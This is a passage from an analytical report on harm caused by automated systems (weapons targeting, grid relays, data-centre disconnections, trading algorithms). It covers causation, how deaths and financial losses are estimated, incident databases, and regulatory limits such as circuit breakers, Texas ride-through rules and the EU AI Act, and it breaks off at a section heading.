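The clearest failure at Minab was that the people approving the target apparently lacked independent information, although it existed and much of it was public. Semafor notes that someone working from the old record would have been unlikely to suspect a mistake without comparing new satellite images with earlier ones. Specialists in civilian harm, whose job includes looking for signs of such mistakes, did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions that changed the team's role.

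The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. This is sensible advice, but it would have helped little here because nothing in the record looked wrong. A rule that someone must check a recent image of every fixed target would apply even when nobody was suspicious. If nobody made that check, a person approved the strike without assessing what was at the site on 28 February. The Pentagon should be able to say in its report whether this happened.

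### Whether such tools can protect civilians

Supporters of targeting software argue that it could prevent this kind of mistake. A program can compare every new satellite image of a site with older ones, which no staff could do by hand for thousands of sites. It could also search public sources for a school's website and, if it found one, block the target until a person had resolved the contradiction. According to The Decoder, the gaps in the American system at Minab are ones that AI is supposed to close. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November Palantir was emphasising civilian protection in its marketing.

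Faster software could also give people more time to think. If a computer saves an analyst three hours on a target list, she could spend them checking the targets, unless her commanders ask for a longer list instead. RUSI accepts that AI could make targeting more accurate, but concludes that Israel's use of it in Gaza was more about speed than accuracy.

Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, takes a position between the two camps. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody had challenged, and that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so companies do not build them.

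So far there is little evidence that the tools have saved lives. The Brennan Center cites a report that in 2024 Maven's algorithms recognised a tank about 60 per cent of the time in good weather and 30 per cent in snow. They may have improved since then, and recognising tanks was not the problem at Minab. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines American strikes in Somalia, where the military tried out early versions of such software. It reports that civilian harm rose after the software was introduced, and it found no evidence that the software had reduced the harm. In 2017 the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there and began to carry out many more of them, so the software may not have caused the increase.

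## When a machine can be called the cause, and how the harm is counted

Someone who blames a computer for a disaster may mean that the disaster would not have happened without it, that it made the disaster larger, or only that it carried out a person's mistake. These claims need different evidence. The size of the harm can also be uncertain. Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain from the blackout of April 2025, while two statistical studies estimated about 150.

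### Three causal claims

Lawyers often use a but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) applies a version of this test to AI. Editors judge whether the harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the system. If not, the system counts as a cause, though it need not be the only one or even the main one. Knight Capital's order router and the technician who left the new code off one server both count as causes under this test.

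Whether a machine counts as the cause also depends on what one imagines in its place. If the relay on Ohio's Sammis-Star line had ignored heavy loads in August 2003, the line might still have failed, but later. The blackout would have spread in the same way if an engineer had disconnected the line at the same moment.

The test can fail when many machines act together. About 60 data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid in July 2024, and the disturbance would have been almost the same if any one of them had stayed connected. No single data centre passes the test, although the group does.

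The harm a machine added is the harm that occurred with its automatic act minus the harm that would have occurred without it. SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* (2020), from the American securities industry's trade association, reports that the Dow Jones index was down 2.5 per cent at 14:30 on 6 May 2010 and that buyers were already becoming scarce. The large selling program started two minutes later, so it cannot have caused that part of the fall.

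One can test whether a machine only carried out a human error by imagining a clerk in its place who follows the same instruction exactly. Such a clerk at Citigroup in 2022 would have sold the shares too, so the error was the trader's. But replacing people with a program can remove an unwritten check, such as phoning the trader about an odd order.

The table gives the claim that the evidence best supports in each of the main cases.

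| Case | Best-supported claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 3 July 1988 | Carried out a human error | The ship's data were correct, and the captain ordered the attack |
| British Tornado, 22 March 2003 | No harm without it | The crew fired because the computer reported a missile |
| American F/A-18, April 2003 | No harm without it | The launcher fired automatically after a false alarm |
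| North American blackout, 14 August 2003 | Made it larger | Relays spread a failure that began with overgrown trees and an unaware control room |
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | Made it larger | Prices were already falling when the program began to sell |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | No harm without it | Nobody had ordered the extra trades |
| Citigroup, 2 May 2022 | Carried out a human error | The trader typed the amount into the wrong field |
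| Blackout in Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025 | Probably no harm without it | Plants disconnected automatically, which raised the voltage further |
| Crypto crash, 10 October 2025 | Made it larger | Tariff news started the fall, and forced sales added to it |
| School in Minab, 28 February 2026 | Carried out a human error, as far as anyone knows | An outdated record listed the school as a military site |
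| Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | Mostly carried out a human decision | People had chosen to attack the petrol station |
| Northern Virginia, 22 July 2026 | Made it larger (a near miss) | Data centres turned a fault on one line into a regional disturbance |

Some of these judgments are close. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the expert panel's findings, attributes the Spanish collapse to many interacting factors. Several of them may have been necessary, so the automatic disconnections can pass the but-for test without being the main cause. For the 2003 blackout, the answer varies by place, because northern Ohio might have lost power whatever the relays did, while New York might have kept power if they had acted differently.

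### How blackout deaths are estimated

Some deaths are easy to attribute to a blackout. *Four people die in Spain amid mass blackout* (MercoPress, 2025) reported that a couple and their son in Galicia died of carbon monoxide poisoning after using a generator to power a respirator, and that a woman near Valencia died when her respirator lost power. But if an old man has a heart attack after climbing eight flights of stairs because the lift has stopped, his death certificate will probably not mention the blackout.

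Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths:

excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

Researchers count the observed deaths but estimate the expected deaths, the number that would have occurred without the blackout, using a statistical model usually fitted to earlier years. Two careful teams can therefore get different results for the same days if their models differ.

*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's national monitoring system, which collects death notices from 4,128 civil registries. Between 28 and 30 April, 3,630 people died, compared with the 3,483 predicted by the model. The difference is 147 excess deaths, with a 95 per cent interval from −35 to 330. The interval is roughly the range of values that fit the data and the model reasonably well. Because it includes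 zero, the result is compatible with no excess deaths.

Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, built three Bayesian models, which give a range of expected deaths and how probable each value is. The models adjusted for temperature, public holidays and COVID-19, and the researchers used the one that had best predicted deaths in the weeks before the blackout. It estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over the same three days (interval 28 to 300), almost all of them on the two days after the blackout. For Portugal it estimated 6 (interval −65 to 73), which is not a clear excess.

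The first interval includes zero mainly because of how the daily uncertainties seem to have entered the total. The monitoring system's margins for the three days were 60, 61 and 61 deaths. They add up to 182, which is also the margin for the whole period. Adding margins in this way assumes that the model is wrong in the same direction by the full amount every day. If the daily errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the margin would be

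√(60² + 61² + 61²) ≈ 105

This would give an interval from about 42 to 252, which excludes zero. The errors are probably not fully independent, because an infection or a spell of bad weather can last for days. Konstantinoudis and Riou's margin of about 136 falls between the two figures. The studies therefore give similar estimates of the number of deaths, but differ more in their margins of error.

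There are still reasons for caution. García-García and colleagues compared the three days with 161 other three-day periods at the same time of year, and 11 of those had more excess deaths without any such blackout. The studies also differ on which group had the most excess deaths, which was people aged 65 to 84 in the monitoring system's estimates and women over 84 in the Bayesian model's.

Some of the dead may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway. Over the whole week, Konstantinoudis and Riou estimated 72 excess deaths in Spain, with an interval from −202 to 319. Fewer deaths later in the week may have offset some of the earlier excess, but the estimate also becomes less precise as it covers more days.

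Spanish media attributed ten deaths to the blackout, three more than the official count. The true toll was probably higher, since both counts miss most indirect deaths, but these studies cannot show whether it was in the dozens or the hundreds.

New York's official death count was also far below the estimated toll after the blackout of 14 and 15 August 2003. Anderson and Bell's *Lights Out* estimated about 90 excess deaths in the city, with accidental deaths up 122 per cent and other deaths up 25 per cent. According to Simply Statistics' *The power of power* (2012), the city's health department had counted only six deaths, mostly from carbon monoxide, because officials count a death only if someone identifies it as related to the disaster. Deaths stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August, so the blackout had not merely hastened deaths that would have happened within days.

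Heat may explain part of the difference from Spain. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* notes that temperatures were in the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32 degrees Celsius) and that some districts had no power until the following evening. It says people may have died because they had no air conditioning, could not charge medical equipment, or were strained by living without lifts. Spain had mild weather, and its blackout lasted about ten hours.

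The estimate of 90 deaths covers only New York City, where about 8 million of the 50 million people in the affected area lived. It also counts deaths from the blackout rather than deaths caused by automatic switching. To estimate the deaths caused by switching, a researcher would have to know who would have lost power, and for how long, if the relays had acted differently.

### What financial losses measure

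A blackout stops factories and spoils food, and nobody gains the goods that are lost. In a market crash, much of the money that some people lose goes to others. If a program sells a share worth 100 dollars for 60, the seller loses 40 dollars and the buyer gains 40. Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars, but the firms and investors on the other side of its trades gained about as much, valuing the shares at the same later prices.

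Figures for lost market value are even easier to misread. The AI Incident Database's *Incidente 28*, a Spanish copy of its entry on the 2010 flash crash, quotes a description of a "trillion-dollar" stock market crash. Suppose a company has a billion shares at 50 dollars each, and the price drops to 45 while a million of them are sold. The company's market value has fallen by 5 billion dollars, but the sellers received at most 5 million dollars less than at the old price, and the buyers paid that much less. If the price recovers within the hour, the shares of everyone who kept them are worth as much as before.

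The 19 billion dollars often quoted for the crypto crash of October 2025 is the full size of the closed positions, not the amount lost. Traders who had bet on a fall also gained part of what the others lost.

Exchanges can also reverse some losses. Convex's *2010 Flash Crash*, a short history on a market analysis site, reports that some shares traded at 100,000 dollars before the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. But a cancellation can cause new losses. If a trader buys a share for one cent and resells it for 30 dollars, and the exchange cancels only the purchase, she owes a share she no longer has and must buy one at the normal price.

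The effect on ordinary people depends on who had to trade at the bad prices. A worker whose pension fund did not trade during the 2010 flash crash lost almost nothing from the plunge itself, but a small investor whose stop-loss order sold at half price could permanently lose thousands of dollars. Knight's and Citigroup's losses fell mostly on the firms and their shareholders. The crypto crash probably affected more people, since exchanges liquidated at least 1.6 million accounts, although one person can hold several.

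A crash can also harm people who own no investments, if it ruins banks or makes them stop lending. There is no sign that any of these crashes did either. The total loss is therefore a poor measure of the harm, and a million dollars lost by a bank should not count the same as a million lost by a hundred families.

### The comparison with manual control

A record of accidents leaves out the accidents that machines prevented. Newspapers rarely report that a relay disconnected a broken line before it could electrocute someone, or that an air defence battery shot down a missile that would have hit a barracks. Defenders of automation can therefore object that the harm from automatic acts means little until one subtracts the harm that people would have caused running the same grid, market or battery, since an automatic system that kills people may still be safer than one run by people.

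The objection is right for short circuits, because people are far too slow to clear them. Without relays, a grid would burn out equipment and lose power more often, so a badly set relay should be compared with a better-set one rather than with no relay.

The evidence on slower decisions is mixed. In Ohio in 2003, people had an hour between losing the first main line and the Sammis-Star line tripping, but did not cut demand. In Spain, operators had to connect reactors by hand and did not do it in time. People did better in Virginia on 22 July 2026. The Uptime Institute's *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes* (2026) observed that an event usually over in milliseconds took more than ten minutes to resolve. But Brandon Owens, who runs an energy data platform, cites the local utility as saying its operators stabilised conditions within minutes, which was fast enough because the grid had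 a comfortable margin that morning.

The 2010 flash crash allows a partial comparison between human and automated trading. The fund company had earlier sold as many futures, partly by hand, without causing such a plunge. But that sale also used programs that took account of price and time, so the comparison supports using a better program as much as it supports using human traders. The recovery seems to have needed both machines and people. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, manual purchases helped drive prices back up after the automatic pause in trading.

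Air defence is harder to assess. Requiring a crew to approve every Patriot launch in 2003 could have saved only the pilot of the F/A-18, because a crew did approve the shot at the Tornado. One would have to weigh his death against the deaths that ballistic missiles would have caused if slower crews had failed to stop them. One missile hitting a crowded base could have killed more people than the mistaken launch did, but nobody knows how many of the nine missiles a slower crew would have missed, or where they would have landed.

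The case for automatic air defence is therefore plausible, but the number of lives it saved is a guess. For grids, too, comparing two countries would not easily show whether automatic control works better than people. France relies less than Spain on switching reactors by hand, but the two grids also differ in their power plants, voltage limits and links to their neighbours. In a simulation, engineers can change one setting and keep everything else the same, as the investigators of both big blackouts did. This can show which change would have helped in that event, but not how often automatic control does better than people over many years.

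### What incident databases count

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, acknowledges that its monitor of AI incidents probably captures only a subset of them, which limits its use for finding such totals. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how it works. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event, and tags each group with topics. The monitor receives only the groups with an AI tag, about 1,000 a day. Language models then sort these into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI plausibly could lead to harm) and unrelated events. The OECD gives two different figures for the daily result, about 10 and about 30.

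This method will tend to miss relays and other fixed-rule systems, because news about a badly set relay seldom mentions AI and so rarely reaches the language models. The OECD's definition might allow some of these systems. The OECD's *What is AI?* calls the definition "inclusive" and accepts systems that reason with rules people wrote. European law excludes fixed-rule systems more directly than this method does. The European Commission's *Recital 12*, from the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, leaves out systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons".

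Other events enter incident databases because news reports about them mention AI. The OECD's *AI Data Center Power Surge Threatens US Grid Stability and Consumer Costs* (2026) classes the growing demand for electricity as an AI hazard, and its *AI Data Centers Cause Power Grid Instability and Blackout Risks* (2025) covers similar concerns in Texas. In both entries, AI uses electricity from the grid but does not control the grid. Atherton and McGregor tell the AI Incident Database's editors to leave out stories in which AI is "merely adjacent", so one database may list an event that the other rejects.

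AI incident databases treat trading programs inconsistently. The AI Incident Database files *2010 Flash Crash* under incident 28, although the program that started the large sale followed a fixed rule. The OECD's *AI-Driven Trading Linked to Market Crashes and Volatility on Wall Street* combines that crash, the 1987 crash and ChatGPT in a single entry dated May 2023. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok point out in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* that the databases had no entry for the plunge in Japanese and American shares on 5 August 2024, which the International Monetary Fund had linked to algorithmic trading.

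The entries can also be wrong about what happened. The Spanish copy of incident 28 dates the flash crash to 8 May, two days late. Its description gives a modified algorithm as the cause, but one of its automatic classifications lists the main cause as "Human". The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* states that the drone "independently selected" the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, but according to the newspaper investigation, people had chosen it. An AI system wrote the OECD's summary from news reports, and the OECD warns that it does not verify them.

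Such databases are useful for finding cases, but the number of entries measures how often journalists write about AI and harm together. A comparison of grids and weapons based on these counts would underestimate the harm from grids, because most automatic actions there follow fixed rules and journalists are less likely to describe them as AI.

### Responsibility when everyone acted reasonably

Investigators may know exactly which automatic acts caused a harm and still find that nobody was careless. In Virginia in July 2024, the utility, the data centres' owners and the designers of their equipment had all made ordinary choices, and the trouble came from the combination. None of them had done their own job badly, which is the usual test for carelessness.

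The OECD's explanation of its AI definition says responsibility for harmful effects "ultimately rests with humans". That rules out blaming the machine, but it leaves open which person is responsible, and outsiders often lack the facts to work that out. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and the 4,743 reports attached to them, notes that very few developers or users had added an official response. Without their accounts, it is hard to tell what each of them knew beforehand.

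One reply is that an accident changes what counts as reasonable. Before July 2024, the owner of a data centre could fairly say that nobody had warned of this combination. NERC then published an explanation, which the owners, the utility and the grid operator all had time to read before data centres in the same region dropped off the grid again in July 2026. Investigators have not confirmed that the same controls were at work. If they were, "our settings were normal" is no longer a good defence, and responsibility falls on those who knew of the danger and could have changed a setting or required someone else to.

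This reply depends on someone having the authority to act. A grid operator that knows of the danger but cannot inspect its customers' equipment is less to blame than an owner who can change a setting in an afternoon. The reply also does not apply to a first accident that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. There may be no one to blame for such an accident, though a court or a contract can still settle who pays for the damage.

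## Limits on machines that act faster than people

Rules can limit a fast machine in three ways. A bound restricts what the machine may do, such as the largest order a trading program may send. An automatic pause stops it temporarily so that people have time to look. An approval requirement keeps it from acting until a person agrees. Stock markets use both bounds and pauses. Since August 2026, a bound in Texas has required new data centres to stay connected to the grid through short voltage dips. Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether autonomous weapons need limits beyond the existing laws of war, and in November 2026 they again failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

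### Matching the limit to the event

A bound works even if nobody is watching. A pause gives people a chance to judge only if it is long enough. If it begins *s* seconds after the start of the wrong act and lasts *p* seconds, people can prevent the harm that would have followed only if

*s* + *p* > *T*(intervention)

The five-second pause in futures trading in May 2010 was far too short for anyone to understand the crash. It probably worked by giving buyers, many of them computer programs, time to return. Requiring human approval for every action demands the most of people, because they must assess each one and need enough time, independent evidence and the power to refuse.

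| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Spain, 2025 | British Tornado, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | Losses grew for 45 minutes | 78 seconds from the first voltage rise to the sharp one | About one minute |
| Time people needed | 45 minutes | More than 78 seconds | More than a minute, without outside evidence |
| A bound | Would have worked within seconds | Could have helped | Could have worked |
| A pause | Could have worked | Impossible | Might have worked |
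| Approval | Impossible for each trade | Impossible for each trip | Was in place and failed |

Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, far too many for a person to approve. Having a person approve the 212 customer orders behind those trades would not have helped either, because the orders were correct.

Nobody can pause a power grid, because supply has to match demand at every moment. In Spain, the useful limits would have been higher voltage settings and longer delays on the relays. Even then, the grid would have needed some other way to bring the voltage down.

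For the Tornado, the bound would have been narrower criteria for classifying an object as an incoming missile, and the pause would have been a mandatory wait before firing. But if the missile had been real, the Patriot crew could have been killed during that wait.

### Circuit breakers in stock markets

American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the present rules, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below its previous close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent. Neither fall stops trading late in the afternoon, but a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The market stayed open throughout the flash crash of May 2010 because the first halt then required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by a little over 9 per cent.

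Regulators then added limits for individual companies' shares. Each share has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5 per cent either way for large companies. Exchanges may not carry out trades outside the band. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Together, the band and the pause would have prevented most of the sales at one cent in 2010, regardless of which program sent the orders.

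The market-wide breakers halted American trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The fall did not reach 13 per cent on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended and that traders had not rushed to sell before them. But the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

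China had a much worse experience with its new circuit breaker in January 2016. The breaker paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after a 7 per cent fall. It closed the market on its first day and again three days later, when trading ended within half an hour of opening, including the 15-minute pause. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains how a breaker can cause the fall that triggers it. An investor who expects a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with shares. In the paper's model, these sales push the price towards the threshold, and the effect grows as the price gets closer. China's thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the pause had good reason to sell immediately. The American thresholds are 6 points apart,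 which gives the pause a better chance of calming the market. That difference may explain much of the contrast, but the two markets also had different investors and fell for different reasons.

Pauses in trading single shares have a mixed record too. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that pauses on the Nasdaq exchange helped prices absorb new information, but that afterwards prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

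A pause in trading one asset can also disrupt the pricing of others. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which people can buy and sell like shares. Firms that trade these funds normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. When trading in some of those holdings was paused, the firms could not calculate that value and offered less for the fund. Several funds fell much further than the shares they held.

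### Blocking orders and stopping programs

A circuit breaker acts after the price has moved, while limits at the broker can stop a faulty order before it reaches the exchange. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like errors. The rule was in force when Knight's router failed, but Knight had not connected its limit to the router.

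European Union rules also require a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its unfilled orders on every exchange immediately, and to monitor its trading in real time with alerts that appear within five seconds. At its average rate, Knight's router would have built up about 12 million dollars of unwanted positions in five seconds, compared with about 6.65 billion by the end. Someone at the firm would still have had to read the alert and cancel the orders. Cancelling orders also does not undo trades already made.

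Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, but they did not ensure a quick stop at Citigroup's London desk in 2022. An automatic stop at a fixed loss or position size would depend less on people, but it would need a sensible threshold.

The Bank of England is considering whether AI trading requires a way to halt the whole market. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank rejected an accusation by Members of Parliament that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and pointed to its simulations. In June Breeden raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown". She presented this as a question for research, and the Bank has not announced a plan to build either. She also asked whether firms could give their agents objectives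 that include the public interest.

A switch to halt trading by AI agents would be hard to design. If it stopped only AI agents, exchanges would have to know which orders came from them, and regulators lack that information today. It would also stop any agents that were buying, which could deepen a fall in prices. If it stopped everyone, it would resemble the circuit breakers that exchanges already have. A narrower switch for one firm's agents, or for all agents built on one faulty model, looks more useful, provided that firms record which model each agent uses.

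Breeden said relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic". If she is right, regulators will have to depend mainly on limits and pauses to control AI trading, as they already do for older trading programs.

### Ride-through rules for data centres

A ride-through rule requires sites to stay connected to the grid during a short disturbance in voltage or frequency, as long as the disturbance stays within set limits. *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026), from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, presents such rules as a way to keep small disturbances from spreading.

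Texas regulators approved rules, including voltage limits, for large computational sites such as data centres and cryptocurrency mines on 9 July 2026. The rules took effect on 1 August. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) contains the full text.

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time the site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120 per cent | None |
| Above 110 and up to 120 per cent | 1 second |
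| 90 to 110 per cent | No time limit |
| 80 to 90 per cent | 2 seconds |
| 50 to 80 per cent | 0.5 seconds |
| 35 to 50 per cent | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35 per cent | 0.15 seconds |

A site may draw less power during a deep voltage dip. Once the voltage recovers, the site must return to at least 90 per cent of its demand before the dip within two seconds, or within half a second if it transferred its demand to another supply. Sites must also stay connected indefinitely while the grid frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz.

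The rules also limit the counters that kept Virginia's data centres off the grid in July 2024. A site may not disconnect only because it has counted a certain number of voltage dips, if it was required to ride through each of them. If its equipment can't avoid counting, the site must ride through at least six dips in 90 seconds. Virginia had six dips in 82 seconds, all short enough that a site following the Texas rules would have returned to the grid after each one.

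The Texas rules are weaker on high voltage. Until 2028, they allow a site to disconnect if the voltage stays above 108 per cent of normal for five seconds and its equipment needs the protection. High voltage seems to have driven the second wave of disconnections in Virginia in July 2026, and a similar wave could still be lawful in Texas.

The rules also exempt many older sites, mainly those that were running by 14 November 2025 or had their agreements and funding in place by then. A site loses its exemption if it makes a large enough modification. ERCOT may ask exempt sites to reduce demand when the grid is vulnerable, but they can keep their settings.

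According to Utility Dive, a site that fails to ride through a disturbance faces no immediate penalty. It has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to propose a remedy and usually 180 more to carry it out, so the same fault could persist for almost a year. ERCOT can disconnect the site sooner if it poses an imminent risk to the grid.

Industrial electricity users and the Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency firms, argued that ERCOT had no authority to impose such duties on customers. Others doubted that suitable equipment was available. The Data Center Coalition asked for looser thresholds and a later cut-off date for exemptions. ERCOT replied that modern equipment could meet the requirements and pointed to the many times since October 2022 that large sites had dropped off the grid during ordinary faults.

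Some evidence suggests that changing the settings works. Owens describes an industrial site on the Texas coast that cut its demand by roughly 400 to 700 megawatts in each of eight events between 2020 and 2023. ERCOT said that changes to the site's motor drives and controls later improved its ability to keep running through voltage disturbances. Ireland has a similar problem on a smaller grid, where the largest drop in demand from data centres grew from 74 megawatts in January 2022 to 387 in May 2025. Its grid operators have proposed that sites restore 90 per cent of their demand within half a second after the voltage recovers.

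### The first national standards

The rest of the United States has no equivalent rule yet. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued an alert at the highest of its three levels, with seven "essential actions". NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) asks grid companies to collect data centres' protection settings, study what happens if many sites disconnect at the same time, test new sites, install fault recorders and set up direct communications. It also asks them to work with customers "where possible" to improve ride-through, within the limits of the equipment.

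The alert required its recipients to report their progress by 3 August but not to take the actions, and NERC cannot penalise anyone for ignoring them. It went to grid companies, not to the data centres, which choose the settings. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives a good reason for acting in advance. These drops happen in seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses".

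The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which can make NERC's standards binding, wanted more than voluntary timetables. On 16 July it ordered NERC to file the first standards for computational loads by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) left the technical content to NERC. On 22 July, data centres in Virginia dropped 3,800 megawatts of load.

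*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarises the August drafts, which would require site owners to follow operators' instructions, record disturbances and supply data about their sites, including settings for tripping and recovery. Owners would also need a process for choosing protection settings, but the drafts set no minimum ride-through, meaning a voltage that a site has to withstand.

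Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the standards passed their final ballot in October. They would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. In May, NERC was considering thresholds of 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts. The increase matters because the roughly 60 data-centre loads that disconnected in Virginia in 2024 averaged about 25 megawatts. Some probably belonged to larger sites that the standards would cover, but others might be too small.

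Patel (2026) reported on 2 December, in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, that NERC and PJM had submitted separate proposals to FERC in November. PJM began considering its own requirements after the July event. According to Utility Dive, PJM said NERC would not address minimum ride-through until 2027. David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, said, "You really need these requirements in place before the load comes on the system."

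NERC has reasons to leave the ride-through rule until later. The rule is hard to enforce without recorders that show what a site did, and NERC needed authority over data centres before it could require anything of them. But companies are building data centres quickly, and those that open sites before the rule may argue for exemptions, as companies did in Texas. The standard may at least arrive faster than usual, because a draft NERC paper recommends the Texas rules as the starting point, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*.

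### What governments have agreed on weapons

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last rewritten in 2023, limits the time and area of an attack and requires a review of each design. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive this requirement when there is an urgent military need.

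The directive exempts some supervised weapons from that senior review, including those that defend crewed ships and staffed bases against sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment. Weapons such as Phalanx would qualify. The exemption makes sense because delay is most dangerous with these weapons, but the Patriot shootings of 2003 show that defensive use can also kill the wrong people. Exempt weapons must still be tested and must still allow appropriate human judgment.

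The directive binds only the American military. The UN talks could have led to common rules, and the expert group's 2025 draft included limits on a weapon's targets, area, duration and scale of operation. But the talks take place under a treaty that works by consensus, so one country can block a decision, and the November review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could now go through the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide, or negotiate among themselves, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and five European countries on Russia's border have recently left it. If the main military powers stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it could still influence what manufacturers sell and what armies consider acceptable, but it would not bind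 the countries most likely to use these weapons in large numbers.

The United States and China have discussed human control of AI with each other. After a summit in September 2026, the American side announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

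Even a written requirement that people be "involved" would be loose, because a commander who switches a missile defence system to automatic is involved in everything it does afterwards. If the word meant that a person must approve each shot, both countries would have to give up defences they consider essential.

### A ban, limits on use, or existing law

Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign want a treaty that bans weapons without meaningful human control and all autonomous weapons that target people. They argue that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, and that nobody may be answerable for a death that no person chose. A ban also avoids arguments about how much supervision is enough. The main difficulty is checking compliance, because a remotely piloted drone may need only new software to select its own targets. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban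 on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition would cover hardly any existing weapon, because it requires all of three features: nobody can stop the weapon, it kills indiscriminately, and it changes its behaviour by learning.

The International Committee of the Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It would limit the use of other autonomous weapons according to the kind of target, the area and time of the attack, and the presence of civilians. The same drone raises far more false alarms in a district full of civilian vehicles than at the front, so limiting its search area can prevent more of them than greatly improving its software, and the limit works without a radio link.

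The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough. It already requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions and avoid excessive harm to civilians, whatever weapon they use. American officials add that more precise weapons could save civilians and that a treaty might prevent their development. The legal argument is strong in cases like Zaporizhzhia, where people chose to attack a petrol station. If the station was a civilian site, the attack was already illegal, and a new rule about software would probably not have stopped it.

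Existing law gives little guidance to a commander who wants to comply with it. It does not specify how large an area a drone may search, for how long, or how many civilian vehicles may be there. Lawyers disagree about when an attacker must finish verifying the target. Written limits would give the commander definite rules to follow and a court definite rules to apply. They seem more useful than a general demand for human control, although a government that ignores the present law would probably ignore them too.

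### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running electricity, gas, water or heating supplies, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. AI that detects an overheating transformer and disconnects it would probably count, but AI that decides how much each power plant should generate might not, although its mistakes could be just as serious.

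The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test the system, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to interrupt the system and bring it to a safe state, and the maker must help them stay aware of automation bias. A person cannot press a stop button in time to prevent a wrong action by a device that acts in a tenth of a second. The Act lets the form of oversight depend on the risk and on how independently the system works, so makers could rely more on limits built in beforehand.

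These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Even without the delay, they would not have covered the disasters described so far. The Act does not cover the relays in Spain because they followed fixed rules. It also excludes military systems, and its list of high-risk uses does not include trading.

### When a safeguard misfires

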